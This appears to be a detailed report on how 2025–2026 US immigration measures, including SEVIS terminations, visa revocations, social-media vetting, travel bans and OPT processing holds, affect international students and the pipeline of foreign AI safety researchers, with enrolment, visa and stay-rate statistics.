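DHS has only a few grounds for terminating a SEVIS record itself. According to Forum Together's *Revocation of Student Visas and Termination of SEVIS Records*, it can do so if:

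- the government revokes certain waivers it had granted to the student
- a member of Congress introduces a private bill to give the student permanent residence
- DHS publishes a notice in the Federal Register citing national security, diplomatic or public safety reasons

AIP's *Legal opposition to SEVIS record terminations* explains that a student also loses status after a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. A dismissed speeding case does not meet any of these grounds for losing status.

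The government argued in court that terminating a SEVIS record does not by itself end a student's status. Its lawyer, Johnny Walker, told Judge Reyes that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout, and that the termination was a "red flag" for his university to investigate. But the reason entered in SEVIS was failure to maintain status, which Walker conceded was not the right option. According to AIP's *The statutory and administrative basis for student deportation threats* (2026), a graduate who completes OPT gets 60 days to leave, but one who fails to maintain status gets no grace period.

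A graduate on OPT in California brought the most important case. ICE terminated his record on 28 March 2025, and he asked the court to suspend the termination so he could keep working, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Doe v. Trump*. Judge Jeffrey White granted a temporary order on 17 April because the government's reasons did not match the regulation. Judges in many other cases issued similar orders, and DHS began restoring the records on 25 April.

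White still issued a nationwide injunction on 22 May. He found that universities treat a terminated record as a loss of lawful status and that students lose their permission to work. Restoring the record later could not undo the interruption to their jobs and studies. He wrote that the government's actions had "wreaked havoc", Newsday reported.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand* (2025), which White signed on 26 November, sets the injunction's current terms. The government may not arrest the affected students without new information independent of the original reason for the termination. It also may not let the termination harm them legally, which should protect them when they later apply for an H-1B or a green card. It needs the court's approval to reverse a restored record on grounds outside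 the regulation. The case was still open in July 2026.

White's injunction covers only people whose records ICE terminated in March and April 2025. A student who starts OPT in 2027 could face a newer policy, which DHS sent to universities on 26 April 2025, the day after it began restoring records. It lets SEVP terminate a record after confirming that the State Department has revoked the student's visa with immediate effect. DHS reasons that the revocation makes the student deportable. The Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration, an association of college leaders, is challenging the policy, arguing that it required a formal rule. Mass terminations had not resumed by March 2026, according to AIP's *Developments following SEVIS record reactivations*.

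### How many visas the State Department has revoked

| Date of announcement | All visas revoked | Student visas revoked |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | No total given | More than 6,000 |
| December 2025 | 85,000 | More than 8,000 |
| January 2026 | More than 100,000 | About 8,000 |
| 10 August 2026 | More than 175,000 | No figure given |
| 20 October 2026 | More than 300,000 | No figure given |

The roughly 8,000 student visa revocations in 2025 were more than double the number for 2024, according to Fox News' *Trump administration revokes record 85,000 visas in sweeping immigration crackdown*. They equaled about 0.6% of the 1.3 million students DHS checked that spring. At least 6,000 came before the end of August, and the criminal-database check probably accounts for about half of those.

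The State Department said that about 4,000 of the first 6,000 students had broken the law, and that it had revoked another 200 to 300 visas for terrorism, according to BBC's *US revokes 6,000 student visas, State Department says* (2025). The alleged offences were mostly assault, drunk driving and burglary. But CBS News noted in *State Department revokes over 6,000 student visas, citing law breaking and overstays* that the department did not specify whether it was counting accusations, arrests, charges or convictions. The spring matches included dismissed cases, so the 4,000 may include people whom no court had convicted.

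The 2026 revocation totals provide very little information about students. In August the department said that most of the 175,000 revocations were for "criminal activity" (Greene, 2026, *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*). Based on the totals in Reuters' *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026), the department then revoked about 125,000 more in ten weeks, at nearly six times its earlier daily rate. Much of the increase probably comes from a plan to revoke the visas of up to 200,000 asylum seekers. The government would do this gradually, and experts considered the plan largely performative (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026, *Trump administration plans to revoke up to 200,000 visas, official says*).

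AIP found that the State Department declined to restore the visas revoked in spring 2025, but the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) says in *Featured Issues* that it received reports of some being reinstated. Anyone whose SEVIS record ICE restored that spring should therefore also check whether their visa is still valid before leaving the country.

### Revocations over political speech

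A much smaller group lost their visas because of their political views. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the State Department might have revoked more than 300 visas and was still looking for more people. "Every time I find one of these lunatics, I take away their visas," he said, according to Fidelity's *Rubio says US may have revoked more than 300 visas*. He was answering a question about Rumeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had expressed support for Palestinians.

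Öztürk's case shows how one decision can lead to several others. The State Department revoked her visa, immigration officers arrested her on 25 March, and ICE terminated her SEVIS record hours later, according to a court filing by her lawyers at the ACLU (2025). A judge ordered her release on 9 May, but without an active SEVIS record she could not resume her paid work at the university. She got the record restored only after a separate ruling in December 2025.

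The government argues that a visa is a privilege it can withdraw from anyone who threatens public safety or national security. Rubio said he was targeting people who vandalise universities and harass other students. According to Penn State Dickinson Law, the government has alleged "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences" in the cases of some politically active students. Critics say the government uses security as a pretext to punish opinions, and cite revocations over comments about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

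After a trial in a case brought by university professors, Judge William Young in Boston ruled on 30 September 2025 that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens. He also ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting pro-Palestinian students and academics for deportation. Higher courts could still disagree.

Patel's lawyers and the Presidents' Alliance objected that students had no notice and no chance to respond, but the courts have mostly dealt with this due-process objection indirectly. Judge Reyes said at a hearing that the government had acted "with zero due process", but this was not a ruling. Doe, the graduate on OPT, won because DHS had probably broken its own regulations, which the government could try to rewrite. He did not bring a constitutional claim.

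### The announcement on Chinese students

On 28 May 2025 Rubio announced that the State Department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or "studying in critical fields". The department would also look more closely at new applicants from China and Hong Kong. Rubio did not define a critical field, but machine learning would be an obvious candidate. Two days later NAFSA and other education groups wrote to him in protest.

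President Trump was soon more welcoming to Chinese students. In June he said a trade agreement with China would let them attend American universities, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. No large wave of revocations seems to have followed Rubio's announcement, though this is hard to check because the official totals do not include nationality.

An older restriction may matter more to Chinese AI researchers. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers, but not undergraduates, if they had ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. President Biden kept the policy. A consular officer may therefore refuse a visa to someone with a degree from one of several Chinese technical universities, even if they have an offer from an American PhD programme and plan to work on AI safety.

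### The interview pause of May and June 2025

On 27 May 2025 the State Department told its embassies and consulates to stop adding interview appointments for student and exchange visitor visas while it prepared new social-media checks. The cable, which Politico published in part, covered only "any additional" appointments, so students who already had one could apparently still attend. Canadians were largely unaffected, since they do not need a visa to enter as students.

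The department announced on 18 June that consulates would resume scheduling "soon". According to a Washington Post report that NAFSA summarises, the new procedures were to take effect within five business days, or by about 26 June allowing for a public holiday. Each consulate managed its own calendar, so there was no single reopening date, and George Washington University's *U.S. Resumes Student and Scholar Visa Appointments with New Vetting Guidelines* (2025) told applicants to keep checking their own consulate's calendar.

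The pause therefore lasted between three weeks and a month, but it came when students starting in the autumn normally book their interviews. Consulates then had to catch up while doing more work on each case, and the department told them to consider the extra work when deciding how many appointments to offer. According to The Free Press, consulates expediting student applications were to favour universities where foreigners made up less than 15% of students. That put applicants to MIT at a disadvantage, because its share is well above 15%.

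Fewer new students received visas that summer, but the pause was only one of several possible reasons. A student who missed the start of a PhD programme could often defer for a semester or a year. A fellow coming on a J-1 visa for a 12-week summer programme could lose the place altogether if the visa was delayed.

### What consular officers look for online

Every applicant for an F-1 visa must now set their social-media profiles to "public". The consular officer then looks for certain kinds of content. The June 2025 cable listed:

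- hostility towards American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles
- support for foreign terrorists or other threats to national security
- support for unlawful antisemitic harassment or violence

Officers were also told to consider whether applicants with a history of political activism were likely to continue it in the United States.

Officers treat a private account like any other failure to provide information, and must consider whether the applicant is being evasive. Deleting an account just before the interview could also look evasive. The visa form asks for all social-media usernames from the past five years, so an officer may know about a deleted account.

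An officer who finds a worrying post is supposed to investigate further and decide whether the applicant will obey US law and do only what the visa allows. The post does not lead to an automatic refusal, but in practice consulates commonly refuse a visa temporarily while they make further checks, which can take weeks or months. The applicant may not learn which post caused the delay.

AI safety researchers often write publicly about policy, and some have protested outside AI companies. Technical posts about deceptive models are unlikely to interest a consular officer, but the officer might treat harsh criticism of the administration's AI policy as hostility to the government, or organising protests for a pause in AI development as political activism. No refusal on these grounds seems to have become public, but the instructions are vague enough to allow one.

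The State Department extended the checks to H-1B workers and their families in December 2025. By September 2026 the checks also covered J-1 exchange visitors, fiancés, religious workers and several smaller groups, according to the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). On 1 October the department added foreign journalists and people applying for the TN, a work visa for Canadian and Mexican professionals.

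The O-1A is not on the list, so someone with an O-1A petition doesn't have to make their accounts public under this policy, while an H-1B colleague does. But the department says it relies on "every available source of information" for all applicants, so an officer can still look at an O-1A researcher's posts.

The department justifies these checks by saying that "every visa adjudication is fundamentally a national security decision". It has not published figures on how many dangerous applicants the checks have identified, so their benefit is hard to judge. The checks are also hard to challenge in court, because an applicant abroad has to overcome consular nonreviewability. Judge Young's ruling concerned people already in the United States, and the lawsuit that three labour unions filed in October 2025 over the government's monitoring of social media concerns people who already live there.

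### Travel bans and holds on applications

Trump banned or restricted entry for people from 19 countries in June 2025. In December he extended the list to 39, effective 1 January 2026. People from about half of these countries, including Iran and Syria, generally cannot get any visa. For most of the others, including Nigeria, the ban covers immigrant, student, exchange visitor and tourist visas, but not work visas such as the H-1B and O-1A. Exceptions include green card holders and dual nationals who travel on a passport from a country not on the list.

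The ban applies to people who were outside the United States without a valid visa when it took effect. A Nigerian who was already on OPT in Berkeley on 1 January 2026 therefore appears to be exempt, even if they later travel. They would still have to convince a consular officer of this, and they could not easily appeal a refusal. It would be safer to wait to travel until they have an H-1B or O-1A petition, since the ban does not stop Nigerians from getting those visas.

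In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld an earlier Trump travel ban under the president's broad power to restrict entry, which makes the current ban difficult to overturn. USCIS has less freedom to act against people from the same countries who are already in the United States.

In November and December 2025, USCIS froze applications from people whose countries were under the travel ban and announced that it would treat their nationality as a "significant negative factor" in its decisions, according to ARLnow's *USCIS adjudication freezes melted by federal judge* (2026). The freezes covered work permits, green cards and citizenship, according to Reuters' *US judge strikes down Trump policies targeting immigrants from 39 countries* (2026). They followed the shooting of two National Guard members in Washington, for which prosecutors charged an Afghan man. The government said the freezes were a security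 measure that would give it time to vet people more thoroughly.

A graduate from one of these countries could therefore have a job offer but be unable to start work on OPT. Waiting also shortened their OPT, which has to be completed within 14 months of finishing the degree. Someone who graduated on 19 December 2025 and got a work permit on 1 July 2026 would have had less than eight months left.

STEM OPT applicants still had their automatic 180-day extension. For an Iranian researcher whose first year of OPT ended on 2 December 2025, the extension ran out on 31 May 2026.

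Five days later, Judge John McConnell in Rhode Island ruled that USCIS had no authority to suspend processing in this way (Geo News, *US judge strikes down Trump policies targeting immigrants from 39 countries*, 2026). He called the government's justification "pretextual" (Law360, *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*) and vacated the policies, which cancels them for everyone, not only the people who sued. Hepsen argues in *Immigration Ruling Maps Alternative To Universal Injunctions* that this remedy could become a model for other immigration cases.

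In July McConnell refused to suspend his ruling during the government's appeal. He found that the government had not shown it was likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm (Ramirez, 2026, *Judge Blocks Trump's Attempt to Halt USCIS Immigration Processing*). The holds appear to have had no legal force since then, so USCIS should be deciding OPT applications from all 39 countries. But the ruling does not guarantee quick decisions, and an appeals court could revive the policies. Applicants from these countries should apply on the first day they can and warn their employer that the permit may be late.

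### Why foreign travel is risky during OPT

A graduate on OPT who renews an expired visa abroad faces the online checks and, for some nationalities, the travel ban. The State Department has also made renewals slower. Since September 2025 it has required most applicants to attend an interview, including many who could previously renew by post, and it expects them to apply in the country where they live or hold citizenship. An Indian researcher in California can no longer count on an appointment in Mexico or London on the way back from a conference.

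When the online checks were extended to H-1B workers in December 2025, consulates in India postponed many interviews by several months. Workers who had flown home expecting a short visit could not get back to their American jobs.

A graduate on OPT who is stuck abroad can also use up the 90 days of unemployment that OPT allows. They are still employed if the employer keeps them on and lets them work remotely, but the employer may be unable to do this, for example because the research uses computers that they may not access from another country. Each day without a job then counts towards the limit. A small safety group may also be unable to delay a project until the graduate returns.

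Someone with a valid visa has less to worry about, but before leaving they should confirm with their DSO that their SEVIS record is active. They should also carry an I-20 with a recent travel signature, their work permit and proof of employment. The State Department can revoke a visa while its holder is abroad, and a border officer can still refuse entry. The department said in August 2025 that it was continuously reviewing all 55 million people with US visas, so someone who has passed one set of checks could still lose their visa later.

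Short trips to Canada or Mexico are often easier. A long-standing rule called automatic revalidation lets many F-1 students return on an expired visa after 30 days or less if they have kept their status. The rule does not cover anyone whose visa the State Department has revoked, and it generally excludes people who apply for a new visa during the trip. Citizens of Iran and a few other countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism cannot use it either.

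## What visa, enrolment and OPT counts show

US consulates issued 36% fewer student and exchange visas in summer 2025 than a year earlier. New international enrolment fell that autumn by half that percentage, while the number of graduates on OPT rose and did not begin to fall until autumn 2026. These figures are compatible because they cover people at different stages. A student who would have arrived in 2025 might not have looked for a full-time job until 2027, or 2031 after a PhD.

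None of the counts identifies AI safety researchers. The closest groups are computer science students and doctoral students, and only some of the published figures report these groups separately.

### Student visas

The State Department publishes monthly tables of visas by nationality and type. Its *Nonimmigrant Visa Issuances by Nationality* for June 2025 lists 10 F-1 visas and 44 J-1 visas for Albanians, for example. Analysts get a student total by adding up the F, J and M lines (M visas are for vocational courses). Shorelight's *Summer Visa Issuances Declined Sharply Following May Processing Pause* (2026) gives these results:

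| Period in 2025 | Change in F, M and J visas from 2024 |
|---|---|
| June | −50% |
| July | −35% |
| August | −7% |
| June to August | −36%, from 289,752 to 186,160 |
| April to August | −26% |

Shorelight recruits foreign students for American universities, so it has a stake in the subject, but other groups found much the same in the State Department's data. NAFSA reports a 36% fall in F-1 visas alone from May to August, and NAICU's *New Student Visas Dropped 35.6% Last Summer* (2026) gives nearly the same figure for the summer.

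The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, counted 22,149 F-1 visas for Indians from May to August 2025, down 62% from 58,694 a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Indian students hit hardest US visas fall 62 percent, twice than China* (2026). Visas for Chinese students fell 34%, from 61,075 to 40,034. BUILA's *US visa issuance fell by 36% last summer* also reports falls of 72% for Nepal and 52% for Nigeria, but only 21% for South Korea. It quotes Chris Glass, a professor at Boston College, who points out that the countries with the steepest falls, such as India, had supplied most of the recent growth in graduate students.

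The government issued 23% fewer student visas in 2025 than in 2024, according to *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026).

Nobody can yet make the same calculation for summer 2026, because the latest monthly visa table available on 30 October covered February (Niskanen Center, 2026). The Migration Policy Institute's *Temporary Visa Holders in the United States* finds that consulates issued 23% fewer temporary visas of all kinds from October 2025 to February 2026 than a year earlier. But about three-quarters of temporary visas go to tourists and business travellers, and few students apply in winter, so the drop is a poor guide to student numbers.

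### Arrivals

The government also recorded 313,138 arrivals on student visas in August 2025, 19% fewer than in August 2024, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Arrivals from India fell 44.5%. Dawn described these figures as visas issued, which cannot be right because consulates issued only 186,160 student and exchange visas all summer.

Arrivals fell less than visas because many people who land in August are returning from a holiday at home. They got their visas in earlier years, so the pause did not affect them.

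### New students

The Institute of International Education (IIE) surveys nearly 3,000 institutions each year for Open Doors, but publishes the enrolment counts a year late. Its autumn snapshot covers the current term at fewer of them. The 828 institutions in the 2025 snapshot had 63% of all international students, according to IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* (2025).

| Change from the year before | Autumn 2025 snapshot | Full count for 2025/26 | Autumn 2026 snapshot |
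|---|---|---|---|
| New students | −17% | −18% | −15% |
| Undergraduates | +2% | −0.3% | −3% |
| Graduate students | −12% | −13% | −15% |
| People on OPT | +14% | +14% | −6% |
| Everyone, including OPT | −1% | −3% | −9% |

*U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) gives the full count, and *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) gives the latest snapshot. The 2025 snapshot was slightly optimistic but close to the full count, so the 2026 one is probably a fair guide too.

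New international student enrolment fell from 277,118 to 228,123 in 2025/26 (Nair, 2026, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*). A 15% fall the following year would bring it to about 194,000, 30% lower than two years earlier.

New enrolment fell 18%, less than the 30% to 40% drop that NAFSA had warned in 2025 was possible. NAFSA said the visa figures proved its prediction right, but the prediction was about enrolment. Enrolment fell less than visas for several reasons. Many students had got their visas before the worst months, and Canadians do not need one. IIE also counts students as new if they are new to their university, according to EconoTimes' *IIE Snapshot Finds International Student Numbers Down 9% at Responding U.S. Colleges* (2026). Someone who finishes a bachelor's degree in Ohio and starts a master's in California therefore counts as new, but does not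 need a new visa unless they travel abroad.

### Master's students, PhD students and computer science

The drop in graduate students in 2025/26 was almost entirely at master's level. The number of master's students fell 22%, while doctoral numbers rose 3%. The number of Indian graduate students fell 34%.

These totals include students in every year of their course, so they change more slowly than admissions. The number of new graduate students had already fallen 15% in autumn 2024, according to Shorelight's *Understanding the New Open Doors Data*. If that 15% fall applied to master's students and every master's took two years, a 22% fall in the total would mean that about 30% fewer people started a master's in 2025 than in 2024. If every master's took one year, the fall in new students would be 22%. The true figure is probably between the two.

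The doctoral total is an even weaker guide to new admissions. In a six-year PhD program, the entering class is only about a sixth of the students, so a 20% fall in new students would reduce the total by about 3%. Universities could have admitted noticeably fewer foreign PhD students in 2025 and still reported growth in the total if earlier classes were large.

In autumn 2026 the biggest decline was again among master's students, according to Alonso. Some of the missing students had already begun their degrees. Ted Mitchell, president of the American Council on Education, said they had decided that "the risk is too high" (The Korea Times, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*, 2026). He did not say how many had left.

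The number of international students in mathematics and computer science, which Open Doors counts together, fell 6% to 286,168 in 2025/26. The previous year's total was 305,377, according to Particle.news' *International Enrollment in U.S. Climbs to 1.18 Million*. The figures appear to include graduates on OPT, whose numbers rose, so the number of people still studying probably fell by more.

### How many people are on OPT

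The longest series on OPT is DHS data reported by the Congressional Research Service. The number of people authorized for OPT was 154,522 in 2007 and 418,781 in 2024. It rose every year from 2011 to 2019, fell during the pandemic and then passed its old peak.

The series counts everyone who had OPT permission at any time in a calendar year. A graduate who starts 12 months of OPT in July appears in two annual totals, while one who starts 36 months appears in four. The STEM extension, which began in 2008 and became longer in 2016, could double the count of STEM graduates without any more of them starting OPT. The series' growth since 2007 therefore overstates growth in the number of graduates entering the job market each year.

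Of those with permission in 2024, 31% had majored in computer science, or about 130,000 people, and another 18% in engineering.

Open Doors, which separately collects reports from universities, counted 335,785 people on OPT in 2025/26. About 141,000 of them (42%) were on the STEM extension. This is lower than the DHS figure for 2024 because the two sources count differently, but OPT grew by 14% on the Open Doors measure. If the 6% fall in the autumn 2026 snapshot holds nationally, about 316,000 people are now on OPT.

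That was the first fall in five years. Alonso writes that the exact cause is uncertain but probably includes the USCIS hold on applications from travel-ban countries. OPT after graduation also had a backlog of about four months by early summer 2026. Another likely cause is that fewer graduate students started in autumn 2024, since those on two-year master's courses would have finished in spring 2026.

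Newsday's *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (2026) mentions the decline alongside the proposed $70,000 OPT fee, but the fee probably explains little of it. DHS proposed the fee in October, months after most spring graduates had to apply, though rumours of a fee may have discouraged some.

### Do 20% of students use OPT, or 54%?

In its fee proposal, DHS plays down the importance of OPT to foreign students because only about 20% of them took part in 2024. The Institute for Progress objects in *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) that DHS divided one year's participants by all international students, including first-year undergraduates who could not yet apply. The think tank instead uses SEVIS data on people who have finished a degree, and finds that 54% of them use OPT. The rate is 64% in STEM subjects and 67% for PhDs.

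The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a university admits 100 foreign students a year to a four-year degree, and all of them then work on OPT for a year. At any time, 400 people are studying and 100 are on OPT, so the DHS method gives a participation rate of 100 out of 500, or 20%, even though every student eventually uses OPT.

DHS's figure of 20% also looks low. The Congressional Research Service gets 26% by dividing the 418,781 people with OPT permission by all 1.58 million foreign students and recent graduates. DHS may have counted only some of the people with permission, such as those who reported a job.

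The Institute for Progress opposes the fee, but its method is the right one for judging how much graduates rely on OPT. For AI safety, the 67% figure for PhDs is the most useful, although it covers every subject. Some of the other third stay in the country by moving directly to another status, such as a cap-exempt H-1B for a university postdoc, and not everyone who uses OPT stays after it ends.

### When employers would miss a 2025 entrant

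The table shows when a student missing from the autumn 2025 intake would have reached each stage, assuming a STEM degree, a normal course length and a full 36 months of OPT.

| | One-year master's | Two-year master's | Six-year PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 |
| Graduation | Summer 2026 | May 2027 | May 2031 |
| First job on OPT | Autumn 2026 | July 2027 | July 2031 |
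| End of STEM OPT | Autumn 2029 | June 2030 | June 2034 |

This delay explains how new enrolment could fall 18% in the same year that OPT grew 14%. Most people on OPT in 2025/26 had started their degrees between 2021 and 2024, when graduate numbers were higher. The contrast was sharpest for Indians, whose numbers fell 34% in graduate school but rose 27% on OPT.

OPT totals will also fall gradually, because the people on a full 36 months of OPT at any time come from about three graduating classes. If the class that started two-year master's courses in 2025 is a quarter smaller than usual, about 8% fewer graduates of those courses will be on OPT in autumn 2027, because the two earlier classes were the usual size. If the next two classes are equally small, the number will be 17% lower than usual in 2028 and 25% lower in 2029.

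A safety company that hires new PhDs would not notice a smaller entering class in 2025 until about 2031. University groups would notice much sooner, since PhD students start doing research in their first year or two. Summer fellowships could start losing applicants in 2026. The number of AI safety jobs has been growing quickly, so more hiring from other sources could also hide the loss.

If the student only deferred for a year, every date in the table becomes a year later, and employers still get the same person.

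### How much of the fall came from the interview pause

The interview pause from late May to late June 2025 halved the number of student visas issued in June. The number was close to normal by August, but visas for Indians were still down 66% that month. An education consultant in India told The PIE News (reprinted by BUILA) that applicants could not book an interview slot for about two and a half months.

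Any estimate of the pause's effect depends on how many visas consulates would have issued without it. Glass says F-1 visas were already down 14% before the pause. If all student and exchange visas had stayed down 14% from June to August, consulates would have issued about 249,000, or 63,000 more than they did. That difference is about 60% of the summer's fall. But Test Ninjas' *New State Department data* (2026), citing Inside Higher Ed, reports that visas ran close to the previous year's pace until May, which would mean almost all the fall came after the pause began.

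New enrolment had already fallen by 7% in 2024/25, before Trump returned to office and well before the pause. Another 7% fall in 2025/26 would have left about 258,000 new students. The actual number was about 30,000 lower, and this gap is again 60% of the year's fall.

These estimates cover everything that changed after May 2025, including the social-media checks and the June travel ban, so the effect of the pause alone is probably smaller. New enrolment then fell by another 15% from an already low level, even though there was no worldwide pause in summer 2026, which suggests that the 2025 pause was not the main cause of the longer decline.

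Deferral does not seem to explain much either. If the pause had mainly delayed students, many should have enrolled in January 2026. But a survey led by NAFSA found that new enrolment that spring was down 24% from a year earlier for graduates and 20% for undergraduates, according to College Help Guide. Some students who had deferred to January still could not get a visa interview, so they may have given up or gone elsewhere.

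There is some evidence that stricter vetting reduced the number of visas issued, separately from the pause. The worldwide refusal rate for student visas reached a ten-year high, according to Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). The pause could not have raised this rate directly, because a postponed interview is not a refusal. But refusals can also rise for reasons unrelated to social media, such as officers more often doubting that applicants will go home.

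The travel ban accounts for only a small part of the fall in F-1 visas in 2025. It nearly stopped visas for Iranians, who had received just over 3,000 in 2024. India and China, which the ban did not cover, together lost about 57,600 F-1 visas between May and August. Visas for Nigerians halved before the ban reached Nigeria in January 2026. The extended ban could have had a larger effect on the 2026 class.

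Universities mostly blame visas. Of those with falling numbers in autumn 2026, 88% cited the visa application process, 70% travel restrictions, 60% students choosing other countries and 45% cost. Each university could give several reasons, and the survey did not measure how many students each reason kept away. Cost has probably contributed to the longer decline, but it cannot explain why visas halved in one month.

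Cuts to research funding could matter more for PhD students, because their places often depend on a supervisor's grants. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, told the Associated Press that prospective students are worried about this. The number of doctoral students still rose 3% in 2025/26, but that total includes five earlier classes, so it could hide a fall in new admissions caused by the cuts.

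## Where foreign AI PhDs go after graduating

Most foreigners who earned AI PhDs in the United States have stayed there to work, at least at first. But nearly all the research that tracks careers covers people who graduated before 2025. The first figures for 2025 graduates come from physics, where the share of foreigners living outside the United States within months of their PhD rose from 16% to 29% in a year.

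According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*, an annual collection of AI statistics, 64.3% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2019 were international students. Of these, 81.8% stayed in the US and 8.6% took jobs elsewhere. The destinations of the other 9.6% were presumably unknown. Excluding them, about 90% stayed. These figures cover only the graduates' first move, so they don't show how many were still in the US after their OPT ended.

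### How many leave in 15 years

The largest study, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers science and engineering as a whole. It started with about 800,000 PhD dissertations from American universities between 1980 and 2019, more than 90% of the total in those fields. It then used the affiliations listed on each graduate's later papers to work out which country the graduate was working in.

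The hard part of linking graduates to their papers is telling apart people with the same name. For East Asian names, only about 6% of the matches based on name alone were correct. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on people who had listed their own degrees and papers in ORCID, a public registry of researchers. The network compares the subjects of the dissertation and the paper, and takes into account how common the name is and whether the graduate's thesis adviser is a co-author. A second network removes most of the remaining errors. In tests, 97% of the links that remained after both stages were correct, and the method found 86% of all true links.

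A graduate counts as having left the US after two consecutive years in which more of their papers list foreign affiliations than American ones. The two-year rule is meant to exclude short visits and temporary collaborations. The analysis covers the 528,434 graduates with at least five papers. When the researchers checked the results against ORCID career histories, 85% of the graduates classed as having left really had, but the method missed about 20% of those who left. These errors nearly cancel out, so the estimated overall leave rate should be only slightly too low.

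By this measure, about 10% of graduates leave within five years, 20% within ten and 25% within 15. (One caption in the paper puts the five-year rate at 12%.)

These percentages include American graduates, so they understate the share of foreigners who leave. The 15-year rate is about half the foreign share of graduates, so if only foreigners left, about half of them would be gone after 15 years. The true figure is lower because some Americans leave too. For example, if half the graduates are foreign, a tenth of the Americans leave, and the overall rate is 25%, then 40% of the foreigners have left. By the same reasoning, at most about a quarter of foreigners leave in the first five years.

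According to the paper, between 20% and 30% of AI graduates leave the US within 15 years, compared with less than 20% of biotechnology graduates and roughly 30% of mathematics and computer science graduates combined. The range for AI is too wide to show whether AI graduates leave more often than the average graduate.

The AI figure covers people who graduated between 2000 and 2009, before deep learning became dominant in the field. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify AI dissertations and sort them into subfields. One subfield covers AI safety, trust and security, but the researchers published leave rates only for AI as a whole.

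Leave rates have followed the foreign share of graduates, which rose from about 25% in 1980 to 40–45% in the early 1990s and has stayed there since. Destinations have changed more. South Korea and Taiwan were the most common Asian destinations in the 1990s, and China has been since the mid-2000s. Of the 2015–2019 graduates who left within five years, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe.

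Publications are a poor record of careers in AI safety. Someone who joins Anthropic and works on unpublished safeguards may never publish five papers, and neither may a policy researcher who writes briefings for Congress, so Shvadron and colleagues would leave both out, wherever they lived. This probably overstates the leave rate for AI, since graduates who take company jobs in California tend to publish less than those who become professors abroad. But the method also misses people who go home to work for companies that publish little, so the rate could be too low instead.

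The usual alternative is a government survey of people with doctorates, which includes those who don't publish. It samples only about 10% of past graduates, and about 65% of those respond. People who have moved abroad are less likely to answer, which is a serious problem for a study of who has left.

### Who uses the work of people who leave

The same researchers counted patent citations to the graduates' work to see which countries benefit from it. A patent's citation of a paper is a sign, though not proof, that the inventor used the research.

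American-owned patents account for about 70% of the world's patent citations to papers that graduates wrote before leaving the US. For papers written after they leave, the American share falls to about 50%, while their new home country's share rises from about 2% to 10%. Shvadron and colleagues conclude that the US benefits from training foreign scientists even if they later emigrate.

The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the US gets a lasting benefit from training scientists who later leave. American patent owners also make about half of all patent citations to foreign science, most of it by people who never studied in the US. Their continued use of the emigrants' work may therefore reflect the size of the American technology industry more than the emigrants' US training. The 20-point drop is more informative, because it roughly shows how much American companies' use of a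 scientist's work depends on having that scientist nearby.

The graduates who stayed in the US also received 3.7% more scientific citations and 10.4% more patent citations per paper early in their careers than those who left. Either the US keeps somewhat stronger researchers or working there helps people produce more widely used research.

Patents are a poor measure of AI safety research because researchers mostly publish their methods for anyone to use. A company in San Francisco can adopt a test for deceptive models just as easily if the test's inventor has moved to London, but it loses the chance to have that person on its team.

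### Chinese researchers at a leading AI conference

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is a much smaller study that looks more closely at AI. It returns to a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts about 20% of submissions. An earlier project, which Sheehan worked on, had recorded where these researchers did their undergraduate and graduate studies and where they worked in 2019.

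One hundred of them had done their undergraduate degree in China and were at a US institution in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. If the 100 were a random sample, the true share still at US institutions would probably be between 79% and 92%.

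The study uses the country where someone earned their undergraduate degree as a rough proxy for origin, because most people take their first degree at home. This misclassifies people who studied abroad. A Chinese citizen who did their undergraduate degree at Berkeley counts as American, and a Korean who did theirs in Beijing counts as Chinese.

The data also don't include visa status. Some of the 100 may already have had green cards in 2019, in which case the H-1B lottery could not have forced them out. The group included both students and established researchers, and excluded anyone who had gone home before 2019. The 87% figure therefore probably overstates how many new PhDs stay for six years.

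Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-term stay rate of Chinese PhDs at around 90%. Perhaps 40% of all foreign PhDs leave within 15 years. Both figures can be right only if Chinese graduates stay much more often than most other foreign graduates, so the Chinese rate is a bad guide to whether a Korean or Brazilian graduate will stay.

A few departures can also matter more than the percentages suggest. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned, did a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on these and other Chinese models.

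### Fewer researchers are arriving

Stay rates include only people who came to the US. If 90 of 100 foreign graduates in one class stay and 45 of 50 in a later class stay, the stay rate is 90% for both classes, but employers have half as many foreign graduates to hire from the later one.

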